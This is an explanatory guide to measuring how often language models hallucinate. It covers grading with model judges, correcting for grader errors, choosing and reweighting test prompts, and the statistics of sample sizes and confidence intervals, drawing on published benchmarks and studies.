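How a text is split into claims affects its error rate, because it changes the number of claims in the denominator. "Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" could be one claim or two. If the year were wrong, the sentence's error rate would be 100% when counted as one claim and 50% when counted as two. Error rates per claim are therefore comparable only if the same splitter was used for both. Splitting can also hide errors. If a model merges two people with the same name into one biography, each claim may be true of one of them, and the searches will find support for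 every claim.

In the fourth step, the grader will mark a true claim as unsupported if the search misses the evidence, as it may for a minor court ruling. A tester measuring fabrication should separate claims that a source contradicts from claims for which no source was found, and have a person check the second group.

Checking each claim with several searches is slow and costs money, so later work has tried to make it cheaper. Rajendhran and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, trained one small model to extract and check all the claims in a response at once. Its scores correlated with those of an older, slower method at 0.80 for individual responses and 0.94 for whole-system averages, so it is better suited to ranking models than to deciding whether a single answer is sound. Because the older method is also automatic, the comparison would not reveal any mistakes the two share.

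When the user supplies the documents, the grader can check the answer against them instead of searching the web. Artificial Analysis does this for a 2026 test on long medical records, in which three model graders vote on whether an answer is complete and does not contradict the record.

### Using a model as the grader

In most large tests, a language model grades the answers. It receives the question, the answer, the grading rules and usually a reference answer or search results, then returns a label. The grader can process thousands of answers in an afternoon, but it is the same kind of program as the one being tested and can also be wrong.

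Jackson and colleagues compared four models with manual grading and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it matched the human graders best, but they did not publish a figure for the agreement. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched the grader to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, citing "strong agreement with human judgment", also without a figure. The switch and other changes made the same day moved most models' scores on the company's composite index by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points. That is somewhat reassuring, but the composite averages many tests, so a larger change in hallucination rates might barely show in it.

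Wei and colleagues reported that SAFE's verdicts matched those of human crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. They then carefully checked 100 of the disagreements themselves and found that SAFE was right in 76, the crowd workers in 19, and neither in five. If those 100 cases are typical, SAFE was right and the crowd workers wrong on about 21% of all the claims, while the reverse happened on about 5%. The comparison favours SAFE a little, because the crowd workers had judged the claims against Wikipedia and SAFE could search the whole web. Even so, it shows that testers can't assume quick human labels are correct.

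Agreement also depends heavily on which cases the tester includes. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human labels to test automatic detectors on summaries where detectors had disagreed with one another. Even the best detectors available then were right only about half the time. Today's graders are probably better, but high agreement on a random sample may still mainly reflect easy cases, while the answers that determine the hallucination rate are often the hard ones.

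A grader can catch a fabrication only if it has the evidence to check for it. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Artificial Analysis asks model graders to check finished documents without showing them the files that the documents cite. It instructs the graders to judge whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed", and an invented citation can easily be all three. This grading method is reasonable because the test measures the quality of office work, not hallucination, but the scores provide little evidence about fabricated sources.

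A model grader may also favour answers from its own developer's models. In the same test, the company spreads the grading across models from three developers to reduce that bias.

### From an apparent rate to a true one

Two numbers describe a grader's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real hallucinations that it flags. Specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. If the true hallucination rate is t, the grader correctly flags sensitivity × t of the answers and wrongly flags (1 − specificity) × (1 − t) of them. The apparent rate is the sum:

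apparent rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t).

Solving for t gives

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works as long as the grader does better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than one.

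If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of answers, the true hallucination rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.80, or 3.75%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 38 contain hallucinations, and the grader flags 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 962 sound answers. So 60% of its flags are false alarms, and the 8% flag rate is more than double the true rate, even though the grader classifies almost 95% of the answers correctly.

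The size of the error depends on the true rate.

| True rate | Apparent rate with this grader |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 9.0% |
| 25% | 25.0% |
| 50% | 45.0% |

At a true rate of 25%, the missed hallucinations and the false alarms cancel out exactly. A tester who checked the grader only on a weak model with that rate would conclude that its totals were perfect. For a model with a true rate of 1%, the same grader would report almost six times the true rate. Min and colleagues reported that their automatic version of FActScore came within 2 percentage points of the human score. The models they tested produced many unsupported claims, so the result does not show that the method is equally accurate for a model that rarely makes them.

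The correction depends on accurate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the tester estimated the specificity of 0.95 from 100 sound answers, five of which the grader wrongly flagged. The exact 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is 1.6% to 11.3%. If the rate is 1.6%, an apparent 8% corresponds to a true rate of 7.7%. If it is 11.3%, false alarms alone would account for more than 8%, and the formula gives a negative number. The tester therefore knows only that the true rate is between zero and 7.7%. With 1,000 sound answers and 50 false alarms, that range narrows to roughly 1.9% to 5.3%.

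Many published rates ignore this uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Chungpa Lee, Thomas Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction and calculates a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the test answers and the human-checked ones. It also shows how to divide the human checking between sound and faulty answers to make the interval as narrow as possible.

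### Spread that comes from the grader

A grader whose accuracy varies by subject is a more serious problem than an overall rate that is too high, because it can change whether failures appear widespread or confined to particular patterns.

Suppose a model's true hallucination rate is 5% in every subject, and the grader's sensitivity is 0.85 everywhere. Its specificity is 0.97 in most subjects but only 0.90 in law, perhaps because it can't find many real rulings online and marks them as invented. The apparent rate in law is 0.85 × 5% + 0.10 × 95%, or 13.8%. Everywhere else it is 0.85 × 5% + 0.03 × 95%, or 7.1%. The model appears to hallucinate about twice as often in law, but the whole difference comes from the grader's lower specificity there.

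A grader can also hide real differences. Suppose the true rate in medicine is 10%, but the grader has a specificity of 0.98 there and catches only half of the hallucinations because they sound plausible. The apparent rate would be 6.8%, so medicine would look slightly safer than the subjects with an apparent rate of 7.1%, although its true rate is twice as high.

Using one correction for every subject can exaggerate false differences between subjects. Suppose half the answers in the first example concern law. The grader's average specificity is then 0.935, and correcting both groups with that figure gives 9.2% for law and 0.8% for the rest. The overall average is now correct at 5%, but the false difference between the groups has grown from twofold to twelvefold. To find out how fabrication rates vary across categories, a tester has to measure the grader's errors separately in each one.

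### Human checks in every category

One way to do this is to have people check a random sample of the answers in each category and use the results to adjust the model grader's total. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed the general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Count a hallucination as 1 and a sound answer as 0. The estimate for a category is then

the grader's average over all answers + the average of (human verdict − grader verdict) over the checked answers.

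The second term measures how far off the grader's total is, which removes the need to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately. This helps when hallucinations are rare. If the true rate is 5%, only about ten of 200 checked answers contain hallucinations, far too few to estimate sensitivity precisely.

Suppose there are 1,000 answers about law and 1,000 about other subjects, and people check 200 from each group.

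| | Law | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the grader, all 1,000 answers | 13.8% | 7.1% |
| Flagged by the grader, among the 200 checked | 28 | 14 |
| Hallucinations found by people, among the 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Adjustment | −9 points | −2 points |
| Corrected rate | 4.8% | 5.1% |

The false difference has disappeared, but the 200 human verdicts alone would also have given 5% in both groups, so the grader is worth using only if it adds precision. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance, is about 1.5 percentage points for the human verdicts alone. Adding the grader's verdicts reduces it to about 1.4 points in the other subjects but raises it to 2.1 points in law, where the grader makes many more mistakes. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this problem by giving the grader less weight when its verdicts predict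 the human ones poorly.

When hallucinations are rare, it is often better to use the grader to decide which answers people should check than to pick them at random. In law, people could check all 138 flagged answers and a random 200 of the 862 that the grader passed. Suppose they confirm 42 hallucinations among the flagged answers and find two among the 200 passed ones. Each of those 200 stands for about 4.3 passed answers, so the two represent roughly nine, and the estimated rate is (42 + 9) / 1,000, or 5.1%. The standard error is about 0.9 points, compared with 1.2 points if all 338 answers were chosen at random. The weighting is essential because dividing the 44 confirmed hallucinations by the 338 checked answers would give 13%.

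Checking only the flagged answers, a common shortcut, can find the grader's false alarms but not the hallucinations it passed. In this example, the shortcut would give a rate of 4.2%. In the medicine example, where the grader misses half of the hallucinations, it would give 5% when the true rate is 10%.

Checkers should not see the grader's verdict, because they may be inclined to agree with it. They also need enough time and access to the right sources. If they mark real but obscure rulings as invented, as the grader did, the adjustment will leave those errors in place, and law will still look worse than it is. It makes sense to have experts check the sample in categories where the evidence is hardest to find, even if that means a smaller sample.

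## Choosing which prompts to test

Even with perfect grading, a test measures only how often a model fails on the prompts it includes. Suppose a model hallucinates in 40% of its answers to requests for obscure references and 1% of its answers to everything else. Its measured rate would be 40% on a test made up only of reference requests, but about 3% on a test where one prompt in twenty is such a request.

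Testers can take prompts from a product's logs, write new ones, or collect prompts that have already caused failures. Each choice biases the measured fabrication rate, often in a predictable direction.

### Logged user traffic

The most direct source of test prompts is a record of what users asked. If a tester draws requests at random from one month of a chatbot's logs, the failure rate in the sample estimates the rate users encountered that month. The tester should keep duplicate requests so that each question counts in proportion to how often users asked it.

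The companies that run chatbots hold these logs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes how the company uses them to test a model before release. OpenAI takes recent conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and removes details that could identify the user. It then deletes the last answer in each conversation and has the new model write a replacement. Software labels the replacements for various faults, including fabricated facts, and OpenAI uses the share with each label to estimate how often that fault would occur across all traffic.

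Sampling real traffic comes closest to measuring the failure rate that users encounter, partly because it can detect very rare faults. OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's answers, or about one in 1,800, might break its rules on harassment, a rate too low to measure with a few hundred handwritten prompts. Real prompts also include typing errors, half-explained problems and long earlier conversations, which people who write test questions tend to leave out.

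The match still isn't exact, because the earlier answers in each conversation came from the old model, and the user was replying to those. If the new model had answered the first question differently, the conversation might have gone another way. Removing personal details also changes the prompts. OpenAI saw an apparent rise in fabricated facts with GPT-5.5 but suspects that this step caused false alarms. A name in an answer may look invented once the software has deleted it from the user's message.

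To check for such problems, OpenAI also has the old model rewrite its own final answers, then compares the results with the answers the model originally gave users. Without bias, the rates in the two sets should match apart from chance, but they did not. OpenAI describes the method as experimental and some of its biases as significant.

Even unbiased logs reflect what users have learned to avoid. If people stop asking for references after a few bad experiences, the hallucination rate in the logs will fall although the model has not changed.

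Outsiders can check very little of this. They can't see the conversations, the labelled answers or the rules for leaving some users out, and they can't measure how often the labelling software was wrong. Readers therefore have to trust that the company drew and labelled the sample properly, and the result applies only to that company's traffic in one period. An organisation with its own chatbot is in a better position. A law firm, for instance, could sample its staff's requests and pay an outside lawyer to check the answers.

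### Questions written to resemble users'

Most testers have no logs, so they write questions that users might plausibly ask. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, produced for the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit. They collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the UK government's website, and had a language model write questions and expected answers from each page. The model wrote for imagined people of different ages, regions, incomes and levels of education. To avoid the stiff style of machine-written questions, they based the wording on posts from online forums, mainly Reddit. After cleaning the data, they had 22,066 question-answer pairs.

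The wording may be realistic, but the mix of questions probably isn't. The method produced nine pairs per page, so a page that millions of people read counts as much as one that hardly anyone visits. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that quality varied most on specialised or less common questions. If models do worse on those, weighting every page equally makes them look less reliable than they are in ordinary use. The results are also biased in the other direction, because each question came from a single page that contains the answer, whereas real people ask muddled questions that span several pages. Without logs, it's hard to tell which bias is larger.

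The researchers recorded the source page for every question, so anyone with gov.uk's visitor figures could give more weight to questions from popular pages. However, people may not ask chatbots about the same things they look up on the website.

Majithia and colleagues tested seven of their 11 models on 7,355 questions and the four ChatGPT models on a sample of 500. Computer Weekly described the findings as drawing on more than 22,000 prompts, but that is the size of the whole collection.

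Their headline score is not a failure rate either. It combines precision, the share of a response's claims that the expected answer supports, with recall, the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer (capped at one). The score is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the expected answer contains five facts, and a chatbot makes ten claims, four of which match those facts. Precision is 0.4 and recall is 0.8, giving a score of 0.53. The other six claims lower the score even if they are true, because the grader checks them only against the expected answer. When the models saw no worked examples, average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi-K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. A score of 0.87 does not mean that 13% of answers are false.

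The models made serious errors. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, wrongly stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. But the study doesn't provide a rate of such errors that would apply to ordinary use. It better supports the claim that most answers matched official guidance closely, a minority fell far short, and no model declined more than 1.6% of the questions.

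### Questions that specialists choose

Specialists can choose important questions with checkable answers. They may also prefer difficult questions to the routine ones most people ask, which raises the failure rate. Results from a fixed list of questions support claims about the topics on the list and about differences between the models that answered it.

The broadcasters' study of AI and news used such a list, with 30 core questions for the four assistants, according to Radiodays Europe, a radio industry conference. One question, according to the German broadcaster DW, was "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" Asking the same questions in 14 languages works well for comparing languages and assistants, but less well for covering the range of things people ask about the news. If all 22 broadcasters put all 30 questions to all four assistants, 2,640 of the study's 3,000 or so answers came from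 those 30 questions.

The 45% figure counts only answers with a significant issue. SUCCESS, a business magazine, reports that 81% had a problem of some kind. The EBU counted outdated information among the major accuracy errors found in 20% of answers, so even that figure is not purely a hallucination rate. These figures give the rate for all news questions only if the core questions happen to match what people ask.

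In an earlier round, which the BBC published in February 2025, more than half of the answers had significant issues. The drop to 45% is weak evidence of improvement, because the second round added countries and languages. Repeating the same questions in the same places would measure change better. The EBU said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

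A test of financial questions produced an even higher failure rate. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that Saturn, a British company that supplies AI to financial advisers, put 121 questions to 18 models five times each. The 17 models still in use failed 57% of the time on average. To pass, an answer had to include every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required, so an entirely true answer could still fail.

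We can use the breakdown of failures to put rough bounds on the hallucination rate. Fabricated rules made up 6.1% of the failures, or about 3.5% of all answers. Missing figures, limits and deadlines made up another 18.4% of failures, and other kinds of incomplete answer 37.1%. If those incomplete answers contained nothing false, and Saturn put each failure in only one group, then between about 3.5% and 25% of all answers contained a false statement. Where the rate falls in that range depends mostly on failures that Randall does not describe.

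The 57% failure rate also depends on how many hard questions Saturn included. The models failed on 46% of the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, and 88% of the hard ones, which combined several tax rules. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The overall rate therefore can't be applied to ordinary use without knowing what people ask and which models they use. Saturn also has a commercial interest in showing that consumer chatbots give poor financial advice, so it would be sensible to examine its questions and marking rules before relying on the result.

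### Prompts that models have already failed

When models pass nearly all of a test, it no longer shows which of them is better, so developers keep the prompts that models still handle badly. OpenAI built such a set for content that its rules forbid, using cases where its existing models did not give ideal responses. It warns that error rates on this set are "not representative of average production traffic".

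Some simple arithmetic shows how large this bias can be. Suppose a tester has 1,000 prompts. On 900 of them the model hallucinates 1% of the time, and on the other 100 it does so half the time. The tester runs each prompt once and should see about 9 failures from the first group and 50 from the second, an overall rate of 5.9%. The tester then keeps only those 59 prompts. If the same model answers them again, it should fail on about 25 of them, or 43%. More generally, if prompt i has a probability pᵢ of producing a hallucination, the expected rate on the kept prompts is

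(p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N).

The model failed on all 59 prompts the first time and on only 43% the second time, although nothing about it had changed. A developer who ran a new model on the kept prompts could mistake a drop like this for progress. The developer also needs to rerun the old model on them, and even then the comparison favours the new model, because the tester chose the prompts for the old model's weaknesses.

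A set of known failures can show whether a developer has fixed a particular weakness, but not how common that weakness is in ordinary use.

### Prompts built to mislead

For an audit in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, researchers put 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to each of five chatbots in February 2025. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they designed the prompts to resemble common health queries but also to "strain" the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice. LBC's *AI chatbots often ‘hallucinate’ and give inaccurate medical information, study says* lists one of the questions, "Which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy to treat cancer?" This is a leading question because it assumes that some are.

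Half of the 250 answers were problematic, and 20% were highly problematic. The researchers counted an answer as problematic if an ordinary reader who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly end up with an ineffective treatment or come to harm. They also scored completeness and looked for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. An answer could therefore be problematic without containing an invented fact, so the 50% figure is not a hallucination rate.

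The figure is probably higher because the researchers chose subjects where misinformation is common, wrote questions that invited it and included open-ended questions. About 50 answers were highly problematic, and 40 of those came from open-ended prompts, which typically required a list. Testing the same chatbots with only closed questions would have produced a much less alarming result. The researchers acknowledge that their approach may have overstated how common problematic content is.

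Error rates are lower on more ordinary medical questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three newer models on patients' questions about respiratory problems, with 150 answers from each. Major factual errors appeared in 2.7% of answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 5.3% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 7.3% from Grok 4.1. By a broader standard, 12%, 19% and 26% of their answers, respectively, were clinically unacceptable.

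The prompts can't explain the whole gap, because the models, the subject and the definition of failure also changed. A comparison with older models suggests that the prompts may account for less of it than the newer results imply. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues that tested four chatbots, including GPT-4o, on questions from patients seeking medical advice. Between 21.6% and 43.2% of the answers were problematic, depending on the chatbot, and the highest rate is not far below 50%.

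The *BMJ Open* result is evidence of how chatbots from early 2025 handled questions that pushed them towards bad medical advice. This is useful because some patients do ask leading questions, but applying the rate to ordinary health use would require knowing how many do.

### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI also measures hallucinations on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. It describes these conversations as especially prone to hallucination and not representative of all traffic. As with prompts that models have already failed, the hallucination rate will be much higher than in ordinary use, and an unchanged model will seem to improve when it answers the same prompts again.

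Flagged conversations also leave out errors that users don't notice. A plumber may flag a wrong answer about pipe sizes but believe an invented court case. Flagged conversations will therefore overrepresent mistakes about subjects users already know. Some users will also flag correct answers they disagree with. These prompts are useful for checking whether a new model avoids mistakes that annoyed people, but they are poorly suited to finding convincing fabrications.

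### Sampling and reweighting

To estimate a rate for ordinary use, a tester can combine random sampling with separate estimates for each category. Statisticians call this stratified sampling.

1. State the population in one sentence, such as "every request that our staff typed into the company chatbot in September 2026".
2. List the categories before seeing any results. Every request should belong to exactly one.
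3. Estimate each category's share of the population, ideally by sorting a random sample of the logs.
4. Draw prompts at random within each category. A tester without logs can draw from another record of real questions, such as emails to a help desk, but should then describe the population as questions of that kind.
5. Draw extra prompts from categories that are rare or where mistakes are costly. Otherwise the sample may contain too few of them to be useful.
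6. Multiply each category's hallucination rate by its share of the population, then add the results.

The last step is called reweighting. If category h has a share W_h of the population and a hallucination rate r_h, the overall rate is

W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + … + W_Hr_H.

Suppose a tester draws 200 prompts from each of four categories and finds 40 failures in law (20%), 20 in medicine (10%), 8 in coding (4%) and 2 in everyday questions (1%).

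| Category | Hallucination rate | Share of real use | Contribution with equal weights | Contribution with use shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 20% | 5% | 5 points | 1 point |
| Medicine | 10% | 10% | 2.5 points | 1 point |
| Coding | 4% | 25% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Everyday questions | 1% | 60% | 0.25 points | 0.6 points |
| Overall rate | | | 8.75% | 3.6% |

Dividing the 70 failures by the 800 prompts gives 8.75%, the rate for users who ask equally about all four subjects. The rate for the real users is 3.6%. The tester still had good reason to sample the subjects equally. If the 800 prompts had matched how often real users ask about each subject, only 40 would have concerned law, the worst category, and the estimate of its failure rate would have been much less precise.

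The overall hallucination rate of 3.6% doesn't apply to every group of users, because the rate depends on what they ask. Legal questions make up only 5% of overall use but produce 28% of the hallucinations. At a law firm where 70% of requests concern law and the rest are everyday questions, the same model would have a rate of 14.3%. A tester should therefore publish the rate for each category alongside the average, so that readers can estimate the rate for their own mix of requests.

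The shares are estimates too, and mistakes in them carry through to the result. If law were really 10% of use and everyday questions 55%, the overall rate would be 4.55%. The tester also has to decide whether the shares count requests or users. The two can differ considerably, since a few heavy users may send most of the requests. To estimate how often a typical user encounters fabrication, the tester could pick users at random and then pick one request from each.

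Reweighting can correct the balance between categories, but not a poor selection of prompts within a category. If all 200 medical prompts were leading questions about cancer cures, they would still not represent ordinary medical questions after medicine was given its proper weight. The *BMJ Open* and Saturn results have this problem, so their headline rates can't be corrected with a few usage figures.

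### Language, search, instructions and date

The failure rate on the same question can change with the setup, so the description of the population has to include the setup. Whether the model can look things up is often the most important part. The UK government's assistant, GOV.UK Chat, answers only from guidance on gov.uk. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that its accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, under a standard that fails many answers for covering only part of a question. The team also reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions. The developers were assessing their own product, but access to the right pages would plausibly improve accuracy. A rate measured for a chatbot without search should not be applied to the same model with search switched on.

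The system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's message, can also affect the results. In Majithia and colleagues' tests, adding three example questions and answers to the input raised Kimi-K2's average score from 0.75 to 0.80 but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.84 to 0.80. Since the effect can go either way, testers can't apply one standard correction. It is best to test with the instructions that users will have. This is difficult for outsiders if the company keeps its system prompt secret, but they can test the public product instead of the bare model.

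The population can also be divided by language. A service with four subjects and three languages has 12 categories, each with its own share. Gov.uk also publishes in Welsh, but the Open Data Institute's questions are all in English, so they provide no evidence about Welsh speakers' experience.

The model, the questions and the reference answers can all go out of date. UK benefit rates usually change each April, so a correct answer in May could be marked false if the reference answer dates from February. Majithia and colleagues expect their reference answers to start going out of date almost immediately and plan regular updates. The *BMJ Open* researchers questioned the chatbots in February 2025, but by the time their article came out in April 2026, several of the companies had replaced the models. A report should give the month of the test and the exact model version, because readers will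 otherwise assume that the rate applies to the chatbot they are using now.

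## How many prompts an estimate of the rate needs

Even when a tester draws prompts at random from the right population, the measured hallucination rate will differ slightly from sample to sample because each sample contains different prompts. The rate varies less when the samples are larger. If the true rate is 5%, one sample of 100 prompts might contain three failures and the next eight.

### From a standard error to a sample size

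Score each answer 1 if it contains a hallucination and 0 if it doesn't. If the true rate is p, the variance of a single score (its average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

In a reasonably large sample, the measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. The margin of error d is therefore 1.96 × SE, and solving for n gives

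n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

To measure a rate of 5% to within 2 percentage points, a tester needs 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456 independent prompts.

| True rate | Within 1 point | Within 2 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 380 | 95 | 15 |
| 5% | 1,825 | 456 | 73 |
| 20% | 6,147 | 1,537 | 246 |
| 50% | 9,604 | 2,401 | 384 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts. The top row requires few prompts, but its 2-point margin is twice the size of a 1% rate, so a tester who expects few failures should aim for a smaller margin.

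To use the formula, the tester has to guess the rate they are trying to measure. If they guess 5% and the true rate is 10%, 456 prompts give a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points instead of 2. A pilot of 50 or 100 prompts usually gives a good enough guess. The bottom row of the table shows the worst case.

These figures also assume perfect grading. Even if the tester knew that the grader's sensitivity was exactly 0.85 and its specificity exactly 0.95, they would need about 1,230 prompts instead of 456, because false alarms add variation and correcting for them magnifies it.

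### Small samples and low rates

The standard 95% interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, calculated using the measured rate in place of p. If a sample contains no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) gives this flaw as a reason to avoid the interval. Small samples often contain no failures. If the true rate is 5%, about 21% of samples of 30 contain none, so the 95% interval contains the true rate only about 78% of the time.

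The problem is milder with larger samples and moderate rates, but it doesn't disappear. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) ran simulations with true rates anywhere from 0% to 100% and found that standard 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating a separate standard error for each possible true rate. It includes every rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured one. For x failures in n answers, with z = 1.96, its two ends are

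(x + z²/2 ± z√(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²).

| Failures | Standard interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11.4% | 0% to 11.6% |
| 1 of 95 | −1.0% to 3.1% | 0.2% to 5.7% | 0.03% to 5.7% |
| 23 of 456 | 3.0% to 7.1% | 3.4% to 7.5% | 3.2% to 7.5% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to the exact interval, which is often wider than necessary. The Wilson interval is a good default for reporting a rate. The exact interval suits claims that someone is likely to challenge, such as a supplier's promise that fewer than 1% of answers contain hallucinations, because it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

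The bootstrap, another popular method, draws many new samples from the observed answers and records how much the rate varies. If the original sample contains no failures, neither will any of the new ones. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that most bootstrap intervals were too narrow in simulations with fewer than 100 items, and advises against them at that size.

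*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* reports that Wilson intervals are nearly accurate with as few as three trials, while Arawjo's software does not report statistics for fewer than 15. Both positions are reasonable, because no failures in three answers gives a Wilson interval of 0% to 56%, which is valid but too wide to be useful for most purposes.

Better intervals can also raise the number of prompts a tester should plan for. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calculated sample sizes for an interval closely related to the Wilson interval. Measuring a 5% rate to within 5 percentage points required 93 observations, compared with 73 in the table of sample sizes above.

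### Claims that share a response

The sample-size formula is for independent observations, but false claims tend to cluster in the same responses. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set. When questions come in related groups, it recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists already use.

To apply it to claims, take the number of false claims in each response and subtract the number that the average rate predicts. Call the results D₁, D₂ and so on up to D_C, for C responses with n claims in total. Then

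clustered SE = √(D₁² + D₂² + … + D_C²) / n.

Suppose a model gives 100 responses with 20 claims each, and ten of the responses contain four false claims each while the other 90 contain none. The overall rate is 2%, or an average of 0.4 false claims per response. D, the difference between a response's number of false claims and that average, is 3.6 in the ten bad responses and −0.4 in the other 90. The squares of these differences add up to 144, so the clustered standard error is √144 / 2,000, or 0.6 percentage points. The ordinary formula, which treats claims as independent, gives 0.31 points, about half as much.

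Miller, who works at Anthropic, calculated two standard errors for the company's models on each of three tests, one treating the questions as independent and one accounting for related questions. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM repeats each maths problem in ten languages. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio of the second standard error to the first gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

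| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered SE ÷ ordinary SE | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides only about a third as much information about the average score. These ratios show how large the correction can be, but they come from reading and maths tests, so the correction for hallucinations could be different.

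Before the test, a tester can plan with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. If every response contains m claims, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. It is 0 if claims fail independently and 1 if the claims in a response are always all true or all false. With ten claims per response and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The tester therefore needs about 1,277 claims instead of 456, or about 128 responses.

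Longer responses don't reduce the number needed by much. With 50 claims per response, the design effect is 10.8, so the tester needs about 99 responses and has to check more than 4,900 claims. However long the responses are, the tester needs at least 91 of them (0.2 × 456). It is usually better to collect more responses and check a few randomly chosen claims from each.

A pilot can estimate ρ, but only for the quantity it measured. In an experiment on clustered documents, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent rows at the median but 621 at the 95th percentile. A tester who has measured ρ for all false claims should therefore measure it again for invented sources.

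Prompts can cluster too. Majithia and colleagues wrote roughly nine questions from each government web page, so a model with little information about one page may fail on several of its questions. The calculation should then group prompts by page.

### When there are few groups

The clustered standard error is unreliable when there are only a few groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on it were too narrow in small tests. Only a Bayesian model that estimates both the overall rate and how much the groups differ worked at every sample size they tried. They knew of no ready-made non-Bayesian alternative.

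Anglin has since tested a method that needs only a calculator. It divides the number of observations by the design effect, then reduces the result further to allow for the small number of groups. The final figure replaces n in the Wilson formula, while the measured rate stays the same. In simulations with 5 to 50 people who each wrote several texts, the resulting intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

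If ten of the 200 claims in 20 responses are false and ρ is 0.2, the correction reduces the effective sample size from 200 to 71, and the allowance for having only 20 responses lowers it to 63. The Wilson interval widens from 2.7%–9.0% to 1.8%–13.5%.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that calculates Wilson and exact intervals from a table of results. For clustered data, it uses a bootstrap that resamples whole groups, which is much better than resampling single claims but may be unreliable in small tests. In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per person and fewer than 20 people, intervals from a basic version of this method contained the true rate less than 90% of the time. The library's sample-size function is for comparing two models, so a tester who wants the margin around a single rate still needs the formula above.

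Arawjo's package, evalstats, chooses a method based on the type and amount of data. It can also correct for a model grader's mistakes if people have checked at least 15 randomly chosen items. Neither package can detect that ten rows came from the same response unless the tester records it.

### Repeated answers to one prompt

Scores vary for two reasons. Some prompts are more likely than others to produce a hallucination, and the same prompt can produce a sound answer one time and a false one the next. If V_b is the variance between prompts, V_w the average variance within a prompt, and K the number of answers to each of n prompts, the variance of the measured rate is

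(V_b + V_w / K) / n.

Testing more prompts reduces both the error from which prompts were sampled and the error from random variation in answers to the same prompt. Collecting more answers per prompt reduces only the second. Repeats would add nothing if every prompt failed either always or never, and would be as good as new prompts if every prompt had the same chance of failing.

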